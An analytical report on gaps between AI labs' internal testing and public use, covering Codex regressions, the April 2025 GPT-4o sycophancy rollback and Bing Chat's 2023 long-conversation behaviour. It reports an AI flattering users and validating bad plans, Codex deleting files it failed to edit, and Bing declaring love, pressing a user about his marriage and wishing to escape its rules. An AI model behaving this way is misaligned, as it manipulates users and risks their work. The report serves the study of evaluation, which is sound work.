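The public setup was hard to define because it varied between customers. OpenAI used feature flags, which turn a piece of code on for some requests and off for others. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and the team removed more than 60 flags and started removing another 80. This left fewer versions of the public configuration to test, which may have made internal testing more useful by as much as moving the staff did.

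The team also added a better feedback command to the Codex CLI, which let engineers trace a bad conversation reported by a customer to the specific hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A separate group spent the week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware. They also trained statistical models to predict whether users returned from hour to hour, using details such as the CLI version, operating system, server cluster and subscription plan. Both methods showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. An employee whose requests went to those machines would probably not have noticed the difference.

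When a conversation has almost filled the space available to the model, Codex compacts it by asking the model for a summary, clearing the conversation and continuing from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used the feature. The number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady in recent weeks, so the growth may have come more from the feature being new than from people attempting longer work. Either way, Codex could get worse for its users on average without any change to the model.

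Some of the other faults were rare. When the model failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which could lose work if the process was interrupted. A bug in how OpenAI restricted the model's choice of tokens occasionally made it switch languages mid-answer, in one case from English to Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, a thousand staff sessions would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such switch, and an English speaker would easily notice a switch to Korean. Staff on the public setup could therefore have caught this bug quite easily, as long as they reported it rather than dismissing it.

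OpenAI ruled out several possible causes, including web search and two months of changes to the prompts. It found that its software had started adding two extra newline characters around the list of tools sent to the model, but concluded that they made no difference. Evaluations of every CLI version from 0.40 onwards showed no regression.

Tibo and the team concluded that no single large fault explained a steady decline. They blamed a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the product, such as connecting more external tools. This explanation is plausible, but the investigation had missed a fault that was severe for the customers it affected.

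### A security change that slowed customers' tools

When Codex runs a program, such as a Python script, the program inherits a set of named values called environment variables. One of them, LD_LIBRARY_PATH, lists the folders where programs on Linux search for shared libraries, and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH does the same on macOS. If the variable is missing, a program may load a slower library or use the main processor when it should be using a GPU, often without an error message.

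OpenAI had earlier given Codex an optional secure mode. It stopped other programs from inspecting the Codex process, which can hold secrets such as API keys in memory. It also deleted all environment variables that began with LD_ on Linux or DYLD_ on macOS, since an attacker can use them to make a program load malicious code. According to a comment in the Linux code, official releases ignored such variables anyway, and the deletion was there "just to be sure". But the programs that Codex started did not ignore them, and they inherited an environment without these variables.

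On September 30, 2025, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin turned these protections on for everyone who used a released build. According to OpenAI's log of code changes (*Commit graph*, 2025), he saw no upside in leaving the choice to users, and anyone who wanted to tinker with Codex could build it from source.

The change reached customers in the first days of October, although the records differ on which version introduced it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, John Zachary Fitch, the outside developer who later diagnosed the fault, dates it to version 0.43.0 on October 1. OpenAI's release notes list it under 0.44.0, a couple of days later. On the morning of October 1, OpenAI's engineers were still packaging a preliminary version of 0.43.0. Either way, the fault was in the public build about three weeks before the investigation began.

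The fault affected people whose programs relied on these variables to find their libraries. Fitch lists users of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs), some users of Intel's mathematics library, and people on shared scientific computing clusters or with unusual library layouts. In Fitch's test, a calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11-fold difference. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for GPU work but gives no timings for them. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) confirms slowdowns of more than tenfold.

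Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fix removed the protections from the Codex CLI but kept them in a separate component that relays requests to the model. According to the accompanying note, OpenAI had added the protections as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem, and a later version could remove the variables from Codex itself while still passing them on to the programs it runs.

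Fitch writes that OpenAI's debugging team investigated for weeks without finding a root cause. This fault cannot explain the complaints as a whole, because they began around the middle of September, two weeks before the change, and many were about the quality of the model's work, which a missing library path does not directly affect. The fault does show that "no single large issue" was a conclusion about the average customer, since a scientist whose calculations had become eleven times slower did have a very large issue.

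It is less obvious why the evaluations missed the slowdown, since they covered CLI versions from before and after the change. Fitch says the deletion happened before Codex's logging and diagnostic tools had started. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was measuring other things. It reported evaluation performance and token use for its version tests, and its detailed study of delays covered its own back-end systems, whereas the slowdown happened on the customer's computer. The models of user retention included the operating system and the CLI version but apparently nothing about a customer's libraries.

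Users said that tasks were taking much longer than expected, and engineers found cases of the model retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5-Codex being very persistent. A tool that had silently become eleven times slower could produce the same pattern, although nobody has published evidence linking the slowdown to these problems.

### Whether staff could have met the fault

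The protections ran only in release builds, not in the debug builds that programmers compile for their own use while looking for bugs. The people who worked on Codex's source code could therefore use it every day without triggering the fault. In the days around the change, for example, one OpenAI engineer tried out a new login feature on a development build, and another set up automated tests that compiled a debug version of Codex, according to the commit log.

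Moving these people to the public build removed that obstacle. The code did not treat employees differently, so an employee who ran a released version on a machine that needed LD_LIBRARY_PATH would have had the same slow tools as a customer. The fault still lasted more than ten weeks after OpenAI gave its order. The fix cites two issue reports, Fitch's and an earlier one, and does not mention staff finding the fault.

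This is surprising because OpenAI's researchers do a lot of work on GPUs. Perhaps their machines found the libraries another way, or they did that work outside Codex, or they noticed the slowness but blamed something else. The order may also have lapsed by then, since OpenAI never announced whether it had declared the investigation resolved.

In December, a user reported that Codex crashed on startup if an environment variable contained certain non-English characters. Michael Bolin (2025) traced the crash to the same protective code and could reproduce it on a release build but not on a development build. He fixed how the code read the variables and added a test, but the code continued to delete the library paths for another month.

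When staff use the public build, OpenAI measures R(public, internal), in the notation used earlier. If no employee's machine depends on LD_LIBRARY_PATH, that number will be zero for this fault even if the builds match exactly. Part of the configuration is on each customer's own computer, and OpenAI can't reproduce all of those setups on its staff's machines.

A simple deliberate test would have exposed the fault. Fitch recommends checking automatically that programs inherit the right variables, which means setting LD_LIBRARY_PATH, asking Codex to run a command that prints it, and comparing the printed value with the one that was set. One run on a release build would have been enough, because the fault occurred whenever the conditions for it were met.

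### How employees' use differs

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on the remaining difference. OpenAI staff wrote this study of Codex usage with outside academics whom the company paid as contractors. It compares OpenAI's employees with organisational users, who have business or enterprise accounts, and individual users, who have personal ones. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that researchers did not have to read them. The figures below describe periods that ended on or around June 11, 2026.

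| | OpenAI employees | Organisational users | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the last 28 days | Nearly all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
| Codex's share of the text the two products generated | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| Codex users who used at least one skill that week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

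An agent is a Codex task running in its own thread, and two agents count as running at once if they overlap for more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI employees, 28.6% ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. Most customers who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with software attached, that tells Codex how to do a kind of job.

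The kinds of work also differ, though less sharply. Software tasks are the most common in all three groups. Organisational users more often use Codex to write and understand code directly, while OpenAI's employees more often use it for research, business administration and engineering operations.

Johnston and colleagues can't compare the length of staff and public tasks, because they estimated task length only for a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. For employees, the nearest equivalent is how long their agents run. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about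 71 hours, which requires several agents working at once. Customers' totals were substantially lower.

These numbers come from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026) points out that no third party has verified them. Johnston and colleagues describe an internal campaign with training sessions and regular feedback, so the article is not quite fair when it says the study does not address whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex. They also say that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. The commercial incentive is a reason to be careful with claims about productivity, but it is less of a worry here, because a company that wanted to promote its internal testing would have little reason to exaggerate how unusual its testers are.

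A bigger limitation for this question is that the study measures usage, not failures. It shows that staff and customers have different mixes of sessions, but not how much more often Codex fails in one mix than in the other. It also describes June 2026, when the gap may have been wider or narrower than it was during the complaints. The Next Web reports that roughly 40% of staff had adopted Codex in August 2025, so many employees may barely have been testing it that autumn.

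### What remains after the builds match

OpenAI does not limit how much its employees use its models, so they may not notice a bug that wastes tokens. A customer with a weekly allowance will soon notice, as some of Anthropic's customers did when the caching bug used up their limits. Customers may also choose a cheaper model or less reasoning to make their allowance last, and employees have no reason to spend much time on those settings.

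Many employees also get new models before the public does, according to a July 2026 feature by Every, a technology publication. Employees using an unreleased model can find faults in it, but they are no longer testing the one customers have. Using unreleased models would have violated OpenAI's October 2025 order if it had still applied in full.

The shared skills may matter even more, because they can hide a weakness from the people best placed to report it. Every describes how Molly O'Connor, an engineer on OpenAI's data platform team, handles recurring problems with Codex. She fixes the problem and may also update the company's shared instructions so that Codex can correct similar ones in future. This is sensible, but her colleagues then stop seeing the problem, while a customer who installs the identical build without those instructions still has it. Nearly all OpenAI staff who use Codex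 use skills in a given week, compared with under a third of customers, so the staff's configuration can differ a good deal even when the software and servers are the same.

OpenAI could reduce some of these differences by asking a group of employees to work for a while as customers do, with ordinary accounts, usage limits, released models and no internal skills. But they would still be OpenAI employees doing OpenAI's work. This also limits what the company can learn by replaying employees' Codex sessions with a new model, since the replays include only the kinds of work that employees used Codex for.

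### Whether heavier use finds faults sooner

Unusual testers can be an advantage, because staff who use a product more heavily should meet some faults before anyone else. If a fault occurs when two agents interfere with each other, an employee running five agents has about ten times as many opportunities to see it as someone running two, because five agents form ten pairs and two form only one. If a fault appears on average once in every 500 hours of agent work, someone whose agents run for 71 hours a day would see it about once a week, while someone whose agents run for 2.5 hours a day would see it about once every 200 days.

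Employees may also use Codex now the way customers will later. Johnston and colleagues say that usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage in outside organisations in mid-2026. If that lag continues, a fault that only employees running many parallel agents encounter today could affect ordinary customers within a year, and OpenAI would have had time to fix it.

This argument works well for faults that depend on volume, long tasks or parallel work. It does not apply to the missing library paths, because ten agents on a machine that doesn't need LD_LIBRARY_PATH are no more likely to reveal the fault than one. It is also weaker for faults that depend on inexperience, because someone who supervises agents for a living will write clearer requests than a beginner and may correct a mistake without thinking of it as a product failure.

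Finding faults early also conflicts with testing exactly what customers have. If employees receive each version of Codex when the public does, they can't find its faults first. If they receive something earlier, it may differ from what the public gets. A lab can mostly do both by giving staff the finished release, compiled and packaged as customers will receive it, a few days early. OpenAI was already packaging preliminary versions of Codex in the week of the security change, so it had something close to this available. It would still have needed an employee with the right kind of machine, or a test written by someone who had considered customers with such machines.

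## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers had doubts and the measurements looked good

A company can get around the differences between its staff and its customers by testing on customers. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In an A/B test, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version in the live product and liked it. OpenAI released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily.

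### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

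Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

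OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation that week and a much fuller one on May 2.

The restored version dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, which includes the March one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The A/B test can only compare a new version with the current one, so if each update is a little more flattering than the last, every comparison may look acceptable while the model becomes much more flattering over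 several updates.

### How the training changed

OpenAI makes these updates by training an existing model further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. When the signals rank responses differently, the weight given to each signal determines which kind the model learns to produce.

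For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward signals together score an honest answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.08 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.12 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.04 points ahead, and thousands of rounds of training push the model towards it.

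OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, as well as running the separate tests. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published the weights, or the results of retraining the model with each change removed in turn, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

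The configuration may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's May 2 explanation doesn't mention this. The system message is unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI still replaced the model after changing the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with that model, also says that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. Most of the fault was therefore in the weights, and anyone who tested the new model could have encountered it.

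### What each stage of review found

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The released version's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model and the model's tendency to mirror them, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

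The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic model can pass such tests and still harm a well-meaning user by praising a bad plan. OpenAI tracked hallucinations (invented facts) and deception too, but mostly to follow its overall progress rather than to decide whether to release a particular model. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle" and not the kind of release that it red-teams.

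Only the hands-on testers objected. OpenAI says some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. It also says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found the candidate too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the decision to launch.

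The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't name it in its formal test results. OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees who lost an argument have a reason to remember it as clear. If the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI had already detected the fault, and its mistake was deciding to release the model anyway.

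In the A/B test, users preferred the candidate model's responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. OpenAI says it launched the model because of these positive signals and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

### Why the testers' doubts did not stop the launch

OpenAI had no rule allowing an objection about a model's personality to block a release. The testers had an impression to set against data from real users. That data included the share of people who came back each day or week, which had become an important measure of success at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the hands-on testers.

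The testers' doubts look justified in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how often such doubts turned out to be unfounded. People who design a model's personality will often dislike something about a new version, so a company that cancelled a release every time an expert felt uneasy might release very little.

Still, the A/B result was a poor reason to dismiss this particular doubt. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence against the testers' concern, but one would expect users to approve if the testers were right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and testers object to 70% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. An update they object to then has a 28% chance of being sycophantic. Suppose also that 90% of sycophantic updates do well in an A/B test, because people enjoy praise, compared with 60% of the others. A good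 A/B result then raises the chance of sycophancy to 37%. With other numbers the size of the increase would change, but there would be an increase whenever users like flattery.

OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to measure what the testers had noticed. For example, it could have described 200 plainly bad ideas to both versions and counted how often each endorsed them. If the old version endorsed 20% and the new one 40%, the difference would be more than four standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI had started one of its own but not finished it.

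### What the A/B test could not detect

An A/B test comes close to measuring R(public, public), the failure rate that customers experience, but only if it counts failures. OpenAI counted ratings, preferences and visits, and a flattering answer can score well on all three.

The thumbs-up ratings were a particularly weak check because OpenAI had just trained the model on them. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up partly measures whether that training worked, and it can't show that the ratings were a bad target.

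Users also rate responses immediately. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and regret acting on it only after spending their savings. By then the A/B test would be over, and they wouldn't go back to change their rating.

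Daily return looks like a longer-term measure, but a test that treats every daily visit as a success will count some of the worst-off users as successes. In March 2025, a month before the launch, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a month-long study of 981 people, which found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. The researchers also suggested prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months, partly because some employees thought the study was too small and poorly designed.

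An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that figure to 0.10%, another 150,000 of 500 million weekly users would show possible signs. An A/B test would need about 76,000 users in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors, and more if the software that identifies such conversations made mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a test of any size would have missed the increase.

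The users in the A/B test probably did like the model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering, and many people complained that they had lost a personality they were attached to. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs, Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and in October he promised a new version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The people who wanted it back missed versions other than the one from late April, and they may not have been typical users. But their reaction makes it hard to argue that the A/B test simply mismeasured what users liked.

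The complaints in April came from the company's most vocal users. Unlike participants in the A/B test, they could explain what was wrong and show each other examples. A person in an A/B test usually sees one pleasant answer at a time, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the answer was good or merely flattering.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* warns that repeated A/B tests could favour a model that teaches people less in each session so that they come back more often. It also says the danger is limited, because a yes-or-no test of a proposed update supplies only one bit of information and so has little power to shape a model. In April the test had somewhat more influence because OpenAI used it to choose among several candidates. The ratings used in training probably had a larger influence, since through them user approval could affect the model over many thousands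 of responses.

### Which gaps explain the miss

The lack of a sycophancy measure explains more of what went wrong than anything else. OpenAI could have used one to catch the fault in the offline evaluations, before any customer saw the model, or in a sample of responses from the A/B test. Asking the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy would also have helped, mainly by turning a feeling that something was off into a specific objection. But that might not have changed the decision, since the newspaper's sources say the testers had identified the problem anyway.

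Short-term ratings helped make the model sycophantic in training, and they also made that model look like an improvement in the A/B test.

Memory is a weaker explanation, because the problem was obvious in the soggy cereal cafe example without any conversation history. ChatGPT can use information from a person's earlier conversations, and OpenAI wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy". An offline evaluation that starts every conversation without memories could miss this effect. But OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, and it did not say that memory caused the April fault or explained why the tests missed it.

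People had also begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI says it had seen less of this a year earlier and had not treated it as a primary focus. This change in usage could explain why evaluations that focused on mathematics, coding and general chat looked good. It can't explain the A/B result, because a random sample of users includes people who want personal advice. Those users may have made the result look better, if people who come for reassurance are especially likely to reward a model that gives it.

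### What OpenAI did about its promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and had done so by August 2025. For GPT-5, it scored responses to conversations that resembled real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On this offline test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main fast model scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the model's responses from early A/B tests, which it had not done in April. Sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

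It also allows a rough check of how well the offline test predicted public behaviour. OpenAI published similar pairs of figures for an October 2025 update to GPT-5, which make it possible to compare four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Models compared | Fall in offline test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 64% | 69% (free), 75% (paid) |
| Poor responses about suicide and self-harm | GPT-5, August and October | 61% | 65% |
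| Poor responses about psychosis, mania and delusions | GPT-5, August and October | 90% | 65% |
| Poor responses to emotional reliance | GPT-5, August and October | 95% | 80% |

The offline tests correctly predicted the direction of every change, and roughly predicted its size for sycophancy and self-harm. They overstated the improvement on psychosis and emotional reliance. One likely reason is that OpenAI built those two tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which makes the old model look worse than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI did all the scoring itself, and the live estimate for self-harm also includes the effect of new safeguards.

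In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that training a model against a sycophancy score may teach it to flatter more subtly, which is better in the short term but won't solve the problem in the long term. The A/B measurement doesn't rule this out, because a scoring method that misses subtle flattery in the offline test will probably miss it in live traffic too.

OpenAI has published less about sycophancy since GPT-5. Neither *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) nor *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety document for the August 2026 ChatGPT update, gives a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure it internally, but outsiders can't check. Both documents report on emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI added to its standard safety tests in October 2025.

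OpenAI made those additions after it launched GPT-5 in August. Three months after the sycophancy episode, it had again released a default model without a launch test for a behaviour it knew to be a concern. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company ran the new tests on the August model, only 51% of its responses were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health. The October update raised these figures to 98% and 93%. The tests were deliberately hard, so the August figures don't mean that most real conversations went wrong.

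The promise to treat behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch is harder to assess, because OpenAI publishes no release notes for launches it blocks. In November 2025 OpenAI confirmed that its pre-release review included the mental health and emotional reliance tests. It released GPT-5.1 that month despite a decline on both, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, although the scores were still well above those of the August GPT-5.

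OpenAI made a similar choice twice in 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline tests about self-harm. With the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unacceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI launched both models. Each time, OpenAI explained that it had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm during online experiments, and said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed.

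This is better than what happened in April 2025, since the online experiments now counted bad responses as well as popularity. The disagreement could be harmless, because the offline conversations are deliberately difficult and OpenAI runs its standard offline safety tests without some of the safeguards that protect real users. But the online experiments may have been too small to detect the decline. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a test with 100,000 messages would include about 50. If the model handled 1% of those badly, tripling that rate would raise the expected number of failures from 0.5 to 1.5. OpenAI has not published the size of these experiments, so the reassurance is hard to evaluate.

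A clearer example of OpenAI acting on a warning after release came in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, ahead of the model's public release in September 2026. A failed behavioural test could therefore block that internal use, but OpenAI introduced the requirement out of concern about security and agents acting without permission, so it is weak evidence about whether a complaint about ChatGPT's personality could now stop a launch.

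OpenAI promised the opt-in alpha phase only "in some cases", and its release notes up to August 2026 mention no such phase for any model. It may have recruited volunteers without announcing it there, but there is no public sign that this became a regular step. Volunteers could have helped in April 2025 if OpenAI had asked them to describe the model in their own words, but they would have been less useful if they had only supplied more ratings.

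OpenAI did start describing its updates in more detail, sometimes with known limitations. It also kept using the measure that had favoured the April update. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August, said the company cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but still paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

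## Bing Chat in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025: conversations longer than the tests

Users encountered GPT-4o's flattery within a few messages, but other faults appear only in long conversations. Short test exchanges can miss these faults even when the tested product is identical to the public one. Microsoft ran into this problem after it opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, on February 7, 2023, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (Microsoft, 2023). The model is several generations old and its behaviour doesn't show how current chatbots behave, but the reasons Microsoft failed to anticipate the problem still apply.

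### What Microsoft tested before the launch

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) describes two stages of testing. In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 without any added safeguards, trying to make it produce harmful responses. Later, a team of experts red-teamed the Bing product itself in many rounds, and other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking it. The second stage tested a configuration much closer to the one the public would use.

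Microsoft also developed measures of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), harmful content, and claims that the search results didn't support. A chatbot that gives sulky replies or tells a user it loves them might still score well on all of these measures.

The same document describes a way to test whole conversations. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. But Microsoft revised the document two months after the launch and calls this system "updated", so the system may not have existed in February. The templates also covered only the problems the experts had thought of.

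### Two hours with Sydney

On the evening of February 14, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing for two hours. According to his column, which the NZ Herald republished, he had used it for ordinary searches the week before, and it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. This time he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. Bing wrote that it wanted to be free of its rules. After about an hour it called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and said it loved him. For much of the next hour it tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married.

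Roose then asked for help buying a rake. Bing gave sensible advice with links and went back to declaring its love. Earlier, Bing had written about engineering a deadly virus, and a safety filter appeared to delete the message. The filter did not remove the declarations of love, which were unsettling but not the sort of content Microsoft had built it to catch.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published a little over a week after the launch, acknowledged that Bing could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. It added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people wouldn't encounter it.

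Roose brought out this behavior in one evening with no special tools, so Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, went too far when he told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft could less easily have predicted that people would want to use a search engine this way. It said it hadn't fully envisioned chat as social entertainment, and that a few sessions had lasted two hours. Jordi Ribas, who ran search at Microsoft, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab.

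The tests therefore seem to have missed the behavior mostly because people used the chatbot differently in public than testers had. Scott said that the vast majority of interactions in testing were shorter and more focused than Roose's, though he may have meant the public preview rather than the tests before it.

### How earlier turns change the model's input

Like Claude Code, a chatbot resends the conversation so far to the model with every new message. Bing sent the user's prompt, the recent conversation history, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results. Leaving out the search results, the input for the third reply is

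system prompt + message 1 + reply 1 + message 2 + reply 2 + message 3

A test that uses single messages covers only inputs made up of the system prompt and a first message. However many of these inputs it includes, it has no examples of what the model receives at the third turn or the fiftieth.

If the system prompt is 1,000 tokens long, each user message is 50 and each reply is 250, the system prompt makes up 95% of the input at the first turn and about 6% at the fiftieth. By then the input is almost entirely conversation, although a small share of the text can still have a large influence.

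The model also wrote most of that conversation. Language models learn to continue text consistently, so one hostile reply or declaration of love makes another more likely. Bing's earlier declarations were still in its input after the question about rakes, which could explain why it went back to the subject of love.

Long conversations would go wrong more often even if length had no effect on the quality of each reply, because they contain more replies. If every reply had a 0.5% chance of starting a fault, the fault would appear in 2.5% of five-turn conversations and 22% of fifty-turn ones. Microsoft made the stronger claim that a long history makes the next reply worse. To check this, a tester has to compare replies to the same request after different conversation histories.

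Laban, Hayashi and colleagues made a related comparison in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks that a user would normally state in one message, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem, and had a simulated user reveal them one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 39% lower than when the model got the whole task at once.

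Splitting a task also changes its wording, so the researchers included a control in which the models received all the pieces in one message. The models scored about 95% as well on this control as on the original wording, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. Across turns, the models' best attempts got only about 15% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models tended to guess at a solution before they had all the information and then build on the wrong guess.

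This supports Microsoft's first explanation, that earlier turns can confuse a model. It is weaker evidence about extreme length, because the loss already appeared when the researchers split a task over just two messages. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model stayed polite or safe, and it used models from 2025 or earlier. Some forecasts may not need simulated conversations, since Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns added little to OpenAI's forecasts of public behaviour.

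Roose's conversation was both very long and very personal, so it can't show how much its length and its subject matter each contributed to the chatbot's behavior. Microsoft could have tested this by running short and long conversations about shopping, and short and long conversations about the chatbot's feelings. If the chatbot went wrong only in the long personal ones, testing long shopping sessions and short personal questions would not have revealed the fault.

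### Microsoft's limits on conversation length

On February 17 Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In a second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft reported that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Testers can easily miss a fault that occurs only in rare, long conversations. Suppose 1% of the public's conversations have 50 or more messages, and the fault occurs in a fifth of those. A test of 1,000 conversations with the same mix of lengths would have about an 86% chance of including at least one with the fault. If the test had a tenth as many long conversations, the chance would be about 18%.

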